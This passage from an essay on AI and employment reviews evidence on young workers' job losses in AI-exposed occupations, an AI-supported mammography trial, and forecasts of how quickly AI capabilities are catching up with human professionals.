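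He knew about the two main ways round the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until no judgement is needed, as in a warehouse built for robots, or they can have a machine learn from examples. But he found the results of machine learning mostly "so-so", which was reasonable at the time. Language models have since learned to write, translate and diagnose without anyone stating the rules. The paradox did poorly as a forecast of what machines could do, though it has done better on employment.

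Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) analysed payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

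Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

This looks like what Autor and the expertise research would predict. AI replaces what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but not what people learn on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea by rating how much tacit knowledge each occupation needs, based mainly on how much experience and on-the-job training employers require. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with higher ratings, even after allowing for education. Young people's employment also fell most where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work.

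The better outcomes of experienced workers are weak evidence that AI lacks tacit knowledge. Experienced people would be expected to do well in jobs that require experience. Also, young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. A company that thinks it will need fewer staff can stop recruiting and keep the people it has, which would protect experienced workers for a while even if AI could do their jobs just as well. In occupations with few graduates, the gap extended to workers up to age 30, so experience may offer less protection there.

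AI may not be the main cause. Jobs that are exposed to AI also tend to need a degree, and allowing for this cuts the estimated effect on the young from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the larger estimate is the better one.

Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other jobs, so a return to normal doesn't explain their further fall of about 17 points after that.

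Accounting for the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, which some economists blame for the slowdown, barely changes the estimate. The role of remote work is more disputed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it explains little of the pattern, but other researchers, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much of it.

The biggest reason for doubt may be the payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13 points in the payroll records but 2 points in a national survey, where it could have been due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

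The AI assistant in the customer-support study helped new workers most, which might have led people to expect the opposite result. An employer could respond to such gains by hiring more beginners, because they become useful sooner, or fewer, because each one does more work.

### The radiologists who stayed

Hinton made the opposite mistake. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

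Ten years later there is good evidence that AI improves the reading of scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.

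Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, although this difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

A radiologist with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. A person read every scan, so the trial did not test AI alone. It therefore gives much stronger support to Hinton's reasoning that networks can learn to read images from examples than to his advice to stop training radiologists.

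Following the advice would have left hospitals short of radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. In *Works in Progress* the same year, Deena Mousa cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other tasks, such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans. If AI removed 44% of the reading, as in Sweden, it would save about 16% of a radiologist's time. A modest rise in the number of scans would take up the time saved.

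### Which reasons failed?

The argument for a lasting human advantage with the worst record is that nobody can state the rules for a task. It failed for driving and language, as it had earlier for speech recognition. It was a good argument only until machines began to learn from examples. The claim that a task needs intuition did no better. Deep Blue won at chess without intuition, and in Go a machine acquired something that served the same purpose.

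Each of these arguments described a method engineers were using and assumed they would keep using it. Collins and Thorne may be making the same mistake about language models.

Other reasons for expecting a lasting human advantage have held up so far. Machines still do badly when the evidence they need is missing from the record, such as a baby's grey skin that no nurse wrote down, or when the usual cues are misleading. Both problems come from what a learner has had a chance to learn rather than from how the machine works, so they limit people too.

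The claim that a job contains more than its most visible task has also held up. Hinton overlooked this, as does anyone who concludes from a benchmark that a profession is about to disappear. But the claim concerns how quickly employers can replace people, and radiologists would lose this protection if AI learned the other 64% of their work.

These are all more recent than Dreyfus's argument about chess, so there has been less time to prove them wrong. The freeway ban is less than a month old, and Waymo may fix the problem by spring.

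### How quickly are the gaps closing?

A human advantage may not last long, even when the reason given for it is correct. AI lags on messy tasks, but the evidence so far suggests that it is improving on them at a similar rate to tidy tasks with clear answers. METR found this in its own tests in 2025, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen steeply.

AI is far behind but catching up at some tasks, such as using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that the length of task AI can complete this way is 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figure for software tasks, but doubles about as fast, roughly twice a year. Closing that gap takes about 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if the trend continues, AI's ability to use a screen should reach today's software level in about three years.

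Progress may also be speeding up. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models that reason at length before answering. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks in the autumn studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

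That estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, we do not know whether AI progress on the messy parts of professional work is speeding up as well. If it is, a three-year lag could shrink to a year and a half.

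In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three tasks from his own job and forecast when they would succeed.

| Ho's task | Result in February 2026 | Even odds of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | A working site, but with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that he preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
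| Move a finished article onto two websites | Copied the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

He gave each task only a 5% or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026, so repeating the tasks in January would be an easy test of his forecast.

Ho expected AI to be able to build a website before it could write an article, although he finds the article much easier. He noted that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers and 350,000 writers, and that the writers earn roughly half as much, so AI companies have more reason to work on code. Code is also easier to score. How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to how long they will keep an advantage in it.

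He did not expect to lose his job in 2029 even if all three forecasts came true. He suggested that if AI learns to prepare questions for a podcast, the difficult part becomes asking a good follow-up question during the conversation. It is hard to know what the next such obstacle will be until AI has overcome the last one, and forecasters who say that a job is "just" one task will usually expect the job to disappear sooner than it does.

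A larger panel gave much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Without that assumption the dates would be later, since half of the experts' 80% is a 40% chance by 2050.

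The panel may be too cautious about the pace. In April and May it also predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the time. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that experts expected by December had happened by 8 May.

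But the panel's forecast covers "every" occupation, not only software tasks. Its date depends on the last profession in which AI surpasses humans, so AI could surpass accountants, lawyers and programmers decades before 2050 without proving the panel wrong.
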